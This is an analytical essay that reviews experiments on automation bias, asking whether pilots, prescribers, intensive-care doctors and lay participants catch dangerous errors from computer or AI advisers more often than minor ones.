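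The result is evidence against a general prejudice in favour of computers. However, the students knew how reliable each source was, and operators usually have to guess. A pilot who wrongly believes that the computer is right 99.9% of the time may dismiss a gauge that contradicts it, even without such a prejudice. The scenarios could not produce this mistake, because they supplied the correct figures.

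The scenarios also presented every conflict to the students, and Skitka made sure they understood it before they chose. In terms of the rule for when a check is worth making, the check had already happened, without any effort from the students, and had revealed the disagreement. The experiments therefore show that danger can change what people do about a disagreement once they know of it, but not whether it makes them more likely to discover one.

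Fourteen years later, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested the two explanations more directly and found a third. In their paper, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, which students could check against tank levels, flow rates and other readings. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, so the computer's log showed which readings each student had looked at. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

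In the first experiment, 18 of the 42 students who had an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, although their instructions had warned them to check. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Only 7 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened them all.

The time students spent on each reading suggests that this was not discounting, although it looks similar. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who followed the wrong diagnosis went through the readings as quickly as they had when the aid was right, as though they had seen nothing unusual.

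In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each of the 88 students had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the 11 students who had accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings, four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen, and only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Of the 77 who had rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

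Deliberate discounting was therefore rare, as Skitka had inferred, but failing to look accounted for only about half of the errors. The others came from looking without taking in the information. Eleven people are too few to estimate the proportions precisely, and people may misremember what they noticed. Three of the four who misreported the readings remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which fit the wrong diagnosis, but the actual flow had been much lower. They might have seen the true value and then misremembered it, much as the pilots remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. However, the timings from the first experiment, which don't depend on memory, also suggest inattention.

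If a supervisor responds to danger by opening more displays but not reading them more carefully, the supervisor will therefore catch fewer errors than the number of checks suggests. Manzey and colleagues varied whether students had already seen the aid fail, but not what a wrong diagnosis would do to the capsule. Of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail, 2 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

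## Prescribers and computer advice: do they favour the safer suggestion?

A wrong prescription can cause a few extra days of pain or kill the patient. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, cites a one-month study of 36,200 prescriptions in which 1.5% contained an error, a quarter of them serious. Many doctors now prescribe with computers that suggest treatments or warn about unsuitable drugs, and the consequences of errors by these systems vary just as widely. Doctors can judge some of the danger from the advice itself because they know what the drugs do.

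Clinicians reportedly did not favour the safer suggestions a computer gave them. It is unclear which experiment this claim rests on, and therefore what "safer" meant, who took part, what they chose or whether the study could have detected a preference.

Doctors could favour the safer suggestion in at least two ways. They might reject dangerous wrong advice more often than harmless wrong advice, or they might tend to choose whatever looks cautious, such as leaving out a drug whenever a computer warns about it. Doctors who do the second will prescribe fewer dangerous drugs, but will also withhold useful ones when the warnings are false.

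Reviews of the subject mostly cover other questions. In a 2014 review, McBride, Rogers and Fisk looked for variables that affect how people manage automation errors, a process they divide into detecting, understanding and correcting the errors. Danger could help with one of these without helping with the others. For example, it might make a doctor more willing to overrule a suggestion that already looks wrong, but no more likely to notice the error in the first place.

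Goddard's thesis includes a version of the review she published with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt in 2012. It covers 74 studies, most of them from healthcare and aviation. She discusses how people's experience, confidence, trust, personality and workload affect whether they follow wrong advice, but not whether they resist it more when it is dangerous.

She also pooled four healthcare experiments and found that wrong computer output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Some of those decisions were serious. In Southern's 2009 experiment, doctors in training read a heart tracing, some with an incorrect computer interpretation attached. Of the 56 who had the interpretation, 17 recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of the 49 without it. The interpretation influenced the doctors even though the procedure was serious. Its influence may have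 been weaker than it would have been for a minor treatment, but only a comparison between the two could show that.

### Family doctors and a simulated adviser

For her own experiment, Goddard recruited 26 general practitioners from Britain's National Health Service, who had 2 to 40 years of clinical experience. Each read 20 short cases online that included the diagnosis, typed a prescription for each and rated their confidence in it. A simulated advice system then suggested a treatment, and the doctors could change their prescription but could not go back to the case. The advice was wrong for 6 cases, which the program picked at random, and right for the other 14.

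In one case, a 23-year-old man with an infected elbow had developed fever and chills. The correct treatment was an antibiotic and a painkiller, and the wrong advice was only a painkiller, such as ibuprofen. In another case, about depression, someone who tried out the system before the experiment admitted to being "persuaded" to switch from one antidepressant, fluoxetine, to another, duloxetine, which was the wrong advice. The six wrong suggestions that a doctor saw could differ a lot in the harm they would do, because an untreated infection can spread, while a second-choice antidepressant may work well enough.

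The advice helped on the whole. The doctors' first prescriptions were right in 262 of the 520 cases (50.4%), and their final ones were right in 303 (58.3%). They changed 68 wrong prescriptions to right ones and 27 right prescriptions to wrong ones. These 27 are the clearest commission errors in the experiment, because the doctors had already given the correct answer. Fifteen of the 26 doctors made at least one of these errors.

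Goddard gives the rate of these errors as 5.2% of all cases, or 17.3% of the 156 cases with wrong advice. Both figures understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they include cases where the doctor's first prescription was already wrong. If the doctors were right at first in about half of the cases with wrong advice, as they were overall, then they wrote about 79 correct prescriptions in those cases and changed about 34% of them to wrong ones. By the same reasoning, they accepted about 38% of the correct suggestions that would have corrected a wrong prescription, so they were almost as willing to accept wrong advice as correct advice.

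*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice from a more recent system, an AI model, misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

Goddard's doctors should not necessarily have listened to the computer less. If they had copied every suggestion, 70% of their prescriptions would have been right, compared with the 58.3% they achieved. They did not know how accurate the system was, so it is hard to blame them for holding back. But copying everything would also have meant accepting every dangerous suggestion. If the computer's mistakes were much more harmful than the doctors' own, this could have harmed more patients despite producing more correct prescriptions.

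The experiment cannot show whether that was so. Goddard recognised that prescriptions range from the "gold standard" to the "fatally dangerous", but she scored each answer only as right or wrong and did not analyse the changes by severity of harm. In another 22 cases, doctors changed a prescription but its score stayed the same because both versions were right or both were wrong. Where both were wrong, the change could have turned a harmless mistake into a dangerous one, or the reverse, and the scores would not show it.

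Even with a harm rating for each suggestion, 27 errors would have been too few to reveal a moderate preference for safety. Suppose that half of the wrong suggestions were dangerous and half harmless, and that the doctors were equally likely to fall for either kind. A split at least as uneven as 19 harmless errors to 8 dangerous ones would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The doctors would therefore have had to fall for the harmless suggestions more than twice as often for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation implies, because some doctors made several of the errors.

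Goddard hoped to recruit 72 doctors. A mailing company sent 3,005 invitations, but only 119 were opened. So few doctors took part that she dropped a planned test of time pressure. Her model of why people rely on computers includes risk, but she did not plan to test it in this experiment.

Her data suggest that doctors changed their minds when they were unsure. On a six-point scale, their average confidence was 3.76 in the prescriptions they went on to change and 4.5 in the others. Doctors with more years of experience also changed fewer prescriptions (correlation −0.61), and those who trusted the simulated system changed more. In the rule for when a check is worth making, confidence reflects how likely a doctor thinks a mistake is, not how bad it would be. A doctor could be equally unsure about a skin cream and a blood thinner, and so equally open to advice on both.

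### Missing alerts and false alerts

Most prescribing systems check the doctor's prescription rather than choose the drug. They display an alert if something seems wrong, such as an excessive dose or an interaction with another drug. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when these alerts fail.

The participants were 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each worked through nine hospital cases on a simulated system, entering a list of three or eight medicines for each patient. One medicine on every list was harmful for that patient, and the students were supposed to leave it out. In three cases the system gave no alerts, and the students knew it was not checking. In three others it correctly warned about the harmful medicine. In the remaining three it gave no warning about the harmful medicine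 and a false alert about a safe one. The students could look up medicines in a standard drug reference on the same screens. They knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them.

| Share of cases | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the harmful medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

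The failure rates in the table measure three different abilities. The 8.3% is for failing to heed a correct warning, the 77.8% for failing to catch a problem the system missed (an omission error), and the 64.3% for failing to catch a false warning (a commission error). The students usually heeded correct warnings but often didn't notice when the system was wrong. A finding that prescribers obey most warnings about dangerous drugs is therefore no evidence that they would have caught the danger without a warning.

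Compared with how the students performed without the system, the two kinds of failure did similar damage. The students caught 50.9% of the harmful medicines without alerts and 22.2% with incorrect alerts, a relative drop of about 56%. The faulty system also reduced their prescribing of safe medicines by about 61%. The omission errors look like the bigger problem at first because the students missed nearly half of the harmful medicines even without the system.

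The 77.8% may overstate the effect of a missing alert alone. Every list had exactly one harmful medicine, and whenever the alert for it was missing, the system also raised a false alert about another medicine. A student who accepted the false alert may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. To separate the two effects, some cases would need a missing alert without a false one.

In Lyell and colleagues' study, a clinical pharmacist graded one of the nine harmful medicines as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. All the errors were bad enough that a doctor should never prescribe the medicine. However, the published results do not separate the grades, so they do not show whether students caught the potentially lethal error more often than the others.

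Such a breakdown would be hard to interpret anyway. The experiment randomly assigned each student's cases to the different kinds of alert, so only about 40 students would have seen the potentially lethal error with incorrect alerts, and about 40 with no alerts. More importantly, there was only one such error. If students caught it more often, the danger could be the reason, but they could equally have studied that drug recently or noticed that the dose looked odd. A better experiment would use several errors of each severity grade, matched for how easy they are to find.

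The published results do show that incorrect alerts increased misses more for some types of error than for others. Without alerts, students missed 57 instances of a wrong drug and 55 of a wrong dose. With incorrect alerts, they missed 116 wrong drugs but only 72 wrong doses. There were 356 cases with incorrect alerts and 324 without alerts, because the researchers excluded some cases in which a planned interruption had not occurred. This is not a difference in harm, since a wrong dose can be trivial or lethal, but any comparison of dangerous and minor errors would need a similar mix of error types in both groups.

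If prescribers don't look harder for the most dangerous errors, a system that is usually right can still do harm overall. Suppose that it warns about nine harmful medicines out of ten, and that each of the nine would do 1 unit of harm, while the tenth, which it misses, would do 100. If students erred at the rates in the table whatever the danger, the expected harm would be 0.491 × 109 = 53.5 units without the system. With it, the expected harm would be

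(0.083 × 9) + (0.778 × 100) = 78.5

The system would prevent most errors but still leave patients worse off. This assumes that students are as careless about the lethal medicine as about the others, and the experiment does not show whether they are. If they had missed the lethal medicine only half the time with the faulty system, the expected harm would have been about 51 units, slightly less than without the system.

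### Warnings that display severity

An alert can state how severe the harm would be, for instance by marking one drug interaction as life-threatening and another as minor. Prescribers would otherwise have to work this out themselves, so the rating should help them decide which warnings deserve their time. They need such help because, as Goddard notes, clinicians routinely disable or ignore alarms that interrupt their work or don't seem to suit the patient.

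The alerts in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues named the type of error and gave details. Neither Lyell and colleagues nor Goddard varied a severity label, so their results can't show whether prescribers respond more to serious warnings than to minor ones.

If prescribers do respond more to grave warnings, they will not necessarily be better at catching false ones. Under the threshold rule from the reactor scenario, a prescriber should leave the drug out once the chance that the warning is right exceeds B / (B + H), where H is the net harm of giving the drug when the warning is right and B is the benefit the patient loses by going without it when the warning is false. If the harm is labelled minor, H might equal B, and the prescriber should leave the drug out only if the warning is more likely right than wrong. If the harm is labelled potentially fatal, H might be 49 times B, which lowers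 the threshold to 2%. A doctor who thinks each warning has a 30% chance of being right should follow the grave one and override the minor one, unless a quick check can settle the matter.

A severity label would therefore lead this doctor to obey more of the warnings marked as grave, whether they were true or false. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning may have been in a similar position. If a trial measured only how many warnings prescribers accepted, every obeyed warning would count as a success, including those that deprived patients of a drug they needed. To avoid this, a trial would have to include some false warnings at each level of severity and record how often prescribers opened the drug reference before deciding.

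Designers also tend to put grave warnings in red or at the top of the screen, which makes it hard to tell whether prescribers are responding to a warning's severity or its prominence. Goddard's review describes an experiment by Berner and colleagues in which doctors were more likely to follow a computer's wrong diagnosis when it was displayed prominently. To isolate the effect of severity, a trial would need to present minor and grave warnings in the same format and change only the words.

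Severity labels can't help when an alert never appears. They might even make omission errors more common, if prescribers come to assume that anything really dangerous would trigger a red warning. The incorrect alerts in the students' cases could have had a similar effect, but the students had no severity labels to give them false reassurance.

Goddard asked the doctors in her study which features matter in an advice system. Seven mentioned an explanation of the advice, five wanted references to the evidence, and nobody mentioned a display of the potential harm. An explanation may be more useful than a severity label for catching errors, because it gives the doctor something to check, whereas the severity label on a false warning is also false.

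### Why a prescriber might not choose the safer option

Leaving a patient untreated is also harmful, so the cautious choice isn't always the safe one. The students' reasons for overriding correct alerts are some evidence that prescribers consider what the patient would lose without the drug. The students often named the condition it was meant to treat, such as vomiting, or wrote that the patient regularly took it. But they may have come up with these reasons after deciding, and the researchers did not vary how badly each patient needed the medicine. They could have done so by attaching the same warning to a drug with a good substitute and to one without.

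The students also made many errors in the cautious direction, failing to prescribe 440 necessary medicines across the experiment. Of these failures, 229 were commission errors after a false alert, and many of the rest were the students' own slips. If "safer" means doing what the warning advises, these students favoured the safer option far too often.

Another reason might be that the harm from a drug usually comes later, and only to some patients. If an unsuitable drug injures 1 patient in 50, a doctor could prescribe it to 30 patients and still have a 55% chance of seeing none of them injured. The doctor would then learn to see the warning as a nuisance. Neither experiment tested this explanation, since the patients were imaginary and participants received no reports of the patients' outcomes. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in their simulation had no consequences, although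 they asked students to act as if the patients were real.

A prescriber may also expect a pharmacist to catch a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. This could weaken the link between danger and care, particularly if pharmacists are better at catching the dangerous errors. If a pharmacist catches 95% of errors that would do 1,000 units of harm and 50% of errors that would do 100, the expected harm from an uncaught error by the doctor is

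0.05 × 1,000 = 50 and 0.5 × 100 = 50

The doctor would then have no more reason to check for the first kind of error than for the second, although the first is ten times as dangerous. These experiments did not test this either, as they had no pharmacist or other second check. A simple test would be to tell half the participants that a pharmacist would review their prescriptions, and see whether they became less careful, and about which drugs.

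Fear of blame could push prescribers to follow the computer's advice whether or not it is safer. Goddard describes a 2008 experiment by Gomaa with 118 auditors, who relied more on a computer aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high. When there was also a high risk that a client's internal controls were weak, they relied on the aid even as they lost confidence in the quality of their own judgements. They apparently wanted a decision they could defend. The auditors faced a personal risk of being sued but were not protecting anyone from injury, so the result may not carry over to medicine. But overriding a warning leaves a record, and a doctor may find it easier to follow a false alert than to justify overriding it.

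## Intensive-care doctors given safe and dangerous AI recommendations

The prescribing experiments counted all wrong suggestions equally, whether they would have caused a rash or a death. Researchers at Imperial College London varied the danger. They wrote one safe and one dangerous AI recommendation for each of six simulated patients and recorded how intensive-care doctors responded. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues) reports where 19 of them looked.

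### Two drugs that can kill in either direction

Every patient had sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis affects up to 50 million people a year and kills about a fifth of them. The blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and the organs receive too little oxygen. Doctors give fluid through a vein to refill the circulation, and a vasopressor (here noradrenaline), a drug that narrows the vessels to raise blood pressure.

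Too little fluid or noradrenaline leaves the organs short of blood. Too much fluid can flood the lungs, while too much noradrenaline makes the heart pump against greater resistance, which is especially dangerous if its valves leak. Nobody knows the best dose between these extremes for a particular patient, and doctors disagree widely. Before the 19 doctors saw any advice, their fluid doses differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 millilitres an hour, and their noradrenaline doses by a mean of 0.04 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

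Each doctor saw all six patients in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers. The doctor examined the patient, chose a dose of each drug for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if they were senior). A screen then showed the AI's doses with four kinds of explanation. The doctor chose the doses again and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically.

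The researchers invented the recommendations instead of using a real AI. They told the doctors that the system had performed well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe, to build some trust.

| Patient | Fluid (ml/h), safe | Fluid, unsafe | Noradrenaline (mcg/kg/min), safe | Noradrenaline, unsafe |
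|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 50, pneumonia | 900 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, 84, urinary infection | 70 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| Woman, 42, Covid and a new infection | 50 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Man, 63, perforated bowel | 236 | 20 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Woman, 33, infected heart valves | 30 | 278 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Man, 29, flesh-eating infection | 0 | 377 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

### How many unsafe recommendations the doctors stopped

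In the 2025 paper, doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (about 63) and 29% of the 152 safe ones, which is the fair comparison. The abstract says that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations, against 29% for safe ones, but these percentages are shares of recommendations, not of clinicians. The 92% also includes about seven unsafe recommendations that the doctors did not stop but on which they wanted a senior opinion, while the 29% includes no such cases.

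The gap between safe and dangerous recommendations is smaller than the abstract suggests if we count requests for help on both sides. The doctors wanted a senior opinion in 36% of the cases with safe advice, so they stopped or escalated between 36% and 65% of the safe recommendations, depending on how many they both stopped and escalated. That is still lower than the 92% for dangerous recommendations.

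Doctors asked for a senior colleague's help in about seven of the 13 cases where they let an unsafe dose through. Festor and colleagues reason that the senior colleague would most likely have rejected the dose. That is a sensible way to judge the safety of a ward, but a request for help does not show that the doctor had noticed the error. Doctors wanted help in 40% of cases before the AI had recommended anything, and at that rate they would have asked in about five of the 13 cases even if the unsafe dose had not troubled them at all.

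Overall, doctors were more likely to ask for help when the advice was unsafe, doing so in 57% of those cases. Junior doctors, with under five years in intensive care, asked far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). Juniors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because seniors let through about one unsafe dose in six, asking for help might not always have prevented an error.

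The doctors could clearly tell unsafe advice from safe advice. But the experiment does not show whether people catch more of the errors that threaten safety, because it included no wrong doses that would do little harm. Every recommended dose was either dangerous or acceptable.

It is also hard to say how much it matters that doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. A doctor who stops a safe dose may be relying too little on the AI, or may prefer another safe dose in a field with no agreed answer. In practice, the effect would depend on how often the AI was wrong. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were dangerous. If only one in a hundred were, and doctors behaved the same way, about 97% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. After months of sound advice, they might well stop fewer recommendations of both kinds, safe and dangerous, as people do with other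 reliable aids.

### The nurse who argued back

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse challenged the decision with three scripted arguments. If the doctor wanted to stop the dose, the nurse pointed out that the AI had seen thousands more patients than the doctor had, asked what use new technology was if the hospital did not make the most of it, and asked what would happen if something went wrong and the family saw that the doctor had gone against the AI. The last argument appeals to the fear of blame that may have influenced the auditors in Gomaa's experiment.

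Two of the 38 doctors changed their minds, both junior, and both from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. Not all of the other 36 had been under pressure to accept it, because the nurse argued against whatever the doctor had decided. When a doctor had accepted the unsafe dose, the nurse argued for stopping it, for instance by asking whether anyone really understood how the AI had been designed. If doctors stopped about 83% of the doses in these cases too, some 32 of them heard arguments for accepting and six heard arguments for stopping. The nurse would then have persuaded about one in 16 of the first group to accept the unsafe dose, and nobody in the second group to stop it.

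These numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. With two changes in 38 challenges, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. A stranger reading from a script also has less influence than a trusted nurse who has been at the bedside all night, or a consultant who likes the new system.

### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, but the equipment worked for only half of them. These 19 were less senior than the whole group, with an average of 3.6 years in intensive care. Nagendran and colleagues measured attention by counting fixations, the moments when the eye holds still. After the AI's recommendation appeared, doctors made an average of 962 fixations on its screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe.

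The extra attention went mainly to the recommended doses. The explanations drew 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a sample. A larger study might confirm this increase of about a quarter, so the result doesn't prove that doctors ignored the explanations when the advice was dangerous. Studying the explanations would have helped them little, though, because the researchers had attached the same ones to each patient's safe and unsafe doses, and nothing in the text marked either dose as wrong. There was also no relation between how much doctors looked at each kind of explanation and how useful they found it afterwards.

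Unsafe advice did not make the doctors look again at the patient's chart or monitor either. Festor and colleagues describe this as a lack of any outward desire to "debug" the recommendation. But the doctors had finished reading the chart a few minutes earlier and had already chosen a dose. A doctor who has just chosen 0.1 of noradrenaline for an 84-year-old woman can tell that 0.75 is far too much without rereading her blood results.

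The eye-tracking data therefore have the same limit as Skitka's written scenarios. They show that dangerous advice holds the attention of doctors who can already see that it conflicts with their own view, but they do not show that danger makes anyone look for a conflict.

### Why the fluid doses looked different

The doctors' final fluid doses were slightly closer to the AI's dose in unsafe cases (155 ml/h away on average) than in safe cases (171 ml/h away). For noradrenaline, their doses were much further from the AI's in unsafe cases (0.30) than in safe ones (0.04). These distances alone are not enough to conclude that doctors recognised dangerous doses of noradrenaline but not of fluid.

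The doses suggest a more ordinary explanation. Across the six patients in the table, the safe and unsafe doses of noradrenaline differ by an average of 0.36, nine times the typical difference between one doctor's dose and the group's. The safe and unsafe doses of fluid differ by an average of 303 ml/h, only 1.4 times the typical difference for fluid. Doctors disagreed so much about fluid that even safe recommendations were bound to be far from many of their doses.

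The fluid dose was also not always what made a recommendation unsafe. For the women aged 84 and 42, the unsafe fluid dose was within 65 ml/h of the safe one, and the danger came from the noradrenaline dose. For the man with pneumonia, neither recommendation included noradrenaline, and the danger was in giving him almost no fluid. A doctor who gave him 500 ml/h would be 400 ml/h away from the safe recommendation and 460 ml/h away from the unsafe one, which would add a large distance to both averages whatever the doctor thought of the AI.

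Distance from the advice is a poor measure of influence anyway, because it depends on where the doctor began. Festor and colleagues also used a measure that allows for this:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (AI's dose − first dose)

The measure of the advice's influence is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it. It did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, which is uncomfortable given how often the doctors said they would stop the unsafe doses. In absolute terms, their noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. If these shifts were towards the AI's recommendations, and the 19 doctors in the eye-tracking analysis were typical, the doctors moved roughly a fifth of the way from their original dose to the AI's in both cases.

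An average shift of a fifth could mean that every doctor moved slightly towards a dose they had rejected, or that one in five adopted the dangerous dose and the rest did not move. The second reading would fit the 17% of unsafe recommendations that nobody stopped, and the evidence leans towards it. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who wanted a second opinion. In the case of the 84-year-old, the AI's effect on the noradrenaline dose was no longer apparent among doctors who had not asked for help.

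### Extreme doses, and a plan made beforehand

Nobody can prove that a particular dose is wrong in sepsis, so the researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme enough that almost any specialist would reject them. In a pilot test, other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. An eightfold overdose of noradrenaline is easy to notice as well as dangerous, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using such extreme doses may have inflated the share of unsafe doses the doctors stopped.

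The man with pneumonia is a partial exception. His unsafe fluid dose, 40 ml/h, looks ordinary, and the safe dose for two of the other patients was within 10 ml/h of it. It was dangerous only because he was in shock and had received little fluid so far. Errors like this one, which look normal until you know the patient, are probably a better guide to what doctors would miss. But the 76 unsafe trials were spread over six patients, and about a dozen trials per patient is too few to show whether doctors missed this error more often.

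Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested AI advice with naturally occurring errors. Their AI had improved on the original doctors' decisions across 6,928 sepsis patients but did much worse in complicated cases, and they gave 228 American critical-care doctors six of these complicated decisions. Doctors who saw a plain recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. So when the AI's advice was poor, these doctors must still have chosen the best treatment at least 36% of the time, and more often if they rejected some of its good advice.

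That is an encouraging sign that doctors can resist ordinary errors, and a less prescriptive form of advice did worse, at 42.9%. The researchers think the weak recommendations prompted doctors to reconsider their own assessment. But the study measured whether a treatment was the best one, not how much harm the alternative would do, so it provides no evidence that doctors were better at resisting the most dangerous advice.

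The Imperial doctors also had the advantage of committing to a dose before seeing the AI's. They could compare the two, and being asked about stopping the machine then prompted them to consider whether the AI's dose was dangerous. A busy doctor may have neither a dose already in mind nor such a prompt. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Among physicians, explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when they came first.

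Drafting tools reverse the order, because the doctor starts from the AI's text. Biro and colleagues asked primary-care doctors to check AI-written replies to patients, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to epocrates, the doctors in this 2025 study sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. The Imperial doctors let through 17% of the dangerous recommendations. The tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the order, but the gap is a reason for caution in quoting 83% as the rate at which doctors catch dangerous AI advice.

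### Grading AI errors by the harm they could do

A better test would grade many AI errors by severity and count how many of each grade doctors catch. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) did the first half of this well. It used 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means the doctor should do it and 3 or less means the doctor should not. Errors are worse the further the rating is from 5, so doing something rated 1, or leaving out something rated 9, could cause severe harm. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so.

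By this standard, AI systems made potentially severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. (Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37%.) More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. A doctor can see an absurd dose on the screen, but to notice that a vital test is missing, the doctor has to think of the test without help. If dangerous AI errors are mostly omissions, the Imperial experiment tested doctors on a less common kind of error that is easier to catch.

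Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to 101 American generalist physicians in a randomised study. Those with AI assistance wrote better plans than those with conventional resources, although they often left out good recommendations from the AI. The study scored each finished plan, counting severe errors more heavily than mild ones. This score is useful for judging overall safety, but it combines the doctor's own mistakes with the AI mistakes that the doctor let through, and a doctor can raise it by fixing either one severe error or several mild ones. It therefore can't show what share of the AI's errors doctors caught at each level of severity.

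Studies of AI-written medical notes come close to testing this question in other ways. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (the discharge-note study) found one invented item in 50 drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in, but a single invented item is too few to estimate a detection rate. The drafts also had six omissions, but doctors writing the same notes by hand had left out the same items 58% of the time, so these were probably minor.

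In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians reviewed 356 notes that an AI had drafted from recorded visits, and rated each error they found from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. These ratings cover only the errors that the reviewers noticed. If they found, say, 20 severe errors and 80 mild ones, they might have caught every severe error and half of the mild ones, or half of the severe errors and every mild one. Researchers can tell which only if they plant the errors themselves or find them all independently.

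*For the record*, a 2026 review of such tools, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers who corrected every kind of error equally well would also have produced this reduction, so we would need a matching figure for trivial errors to tell whether they were better at catching the serious ones.

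## People advised by an AI when more depends on the answer

Every patient in the Imperial experiment could have died of sepsis, so there were no milder cases in which the doctors might have been less careful. Online experiments can approximate the missing comparison, at least for lay people. Researchers give everyone the same task and the same AI, but raise the stakes of a mistake for some people, chosen at random. Of three sets of these experiments, raising the stakes made people follow wrong advice more often in one and less often in the other two.

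### Diagnosing invented creatures

Studies of high-stakes decisions are often expensive because they need experts. *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?* (Johnson, 2025) instead used an invented medical task that people without medical training could do online. The 52 participants diagnosed imaginary creatures with the help of an AI whose advice was wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Johnson told the raised-stakes group that the disease was life-threatening and put a larger bonus at risk.

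Healthy trust, as in Johnson's title, means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Johnson therefore measured over-reliance in the 12 cases where the AI was wrong and under-reliance in the other 28. The number of correct diagnoses can't replace these measures. If there are only two possible diagnoses, someone who copies the AI every time gets 28 cases right, and so does someone who rejects all 12 wrong suggestions and 12 of the good ones.

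The raised-stakes group took longer over their decisions and over-relied on the AI more. The difference in over-reliance was r = 0.27, where 0 means no difference between the groups. If we treat r as an ordinary correlation, the stakes account for about 7% of the variation in over-reliance, and with 52 people the true r could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. A repeat of the experiment could easily find very little difference.

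It is odd that people who took longer also made more of these errors, since extra time should allow more checking. The paper describes longer thought as going with more deference to wrong advice when the stakes were high, but its statistical model supports a weaker claim. In the ordinary group, each step up in decision time multiplied the odds of correctly rejecting wrong advice by 3.09, which is a coefficient of ln 3.09 = 1.13. The interaction between time and stakes was −1.13. For the raised-stakes group, the effect of time is therefore

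1.13 − 1.13 = 0

which multiplies the odds by 1. Longer thought stopped helping these participants, but it did not clearly make them defer more.

Perhaps they spent the extra time worrying. Or only the most careful people in the ordinary group may have taken their time, while everyone in the raised-stakes group did, so a long decision was no longer a sign of a careful person. Johnson did not assign people to think for longer or shorter times, so we can't tell from the model which explanation is right.

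It is also unclear what "stakes" meant to the participants. The two groups did not differ in their trust in the AI or in their ratings of the task's importance. If the story about a deadly disease had made people care more about the creatures, the importance ratings would probably have risen. The difference in behaviour may instead have come from the larger bonus or from a general feeling of pressure. An experiment to separate the effects of the story and the bonus would need four groups: story only, larger bonus only, both, and neither.

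Pressure does not always have this effect. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 485 people reasoning puzzles and the option of consulting an AI, and limited about half of them to 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the AI, the time limit cut correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. But when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). The fear of losing a bonus may affect people differently from a time limit.

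### Saying "I don't know"

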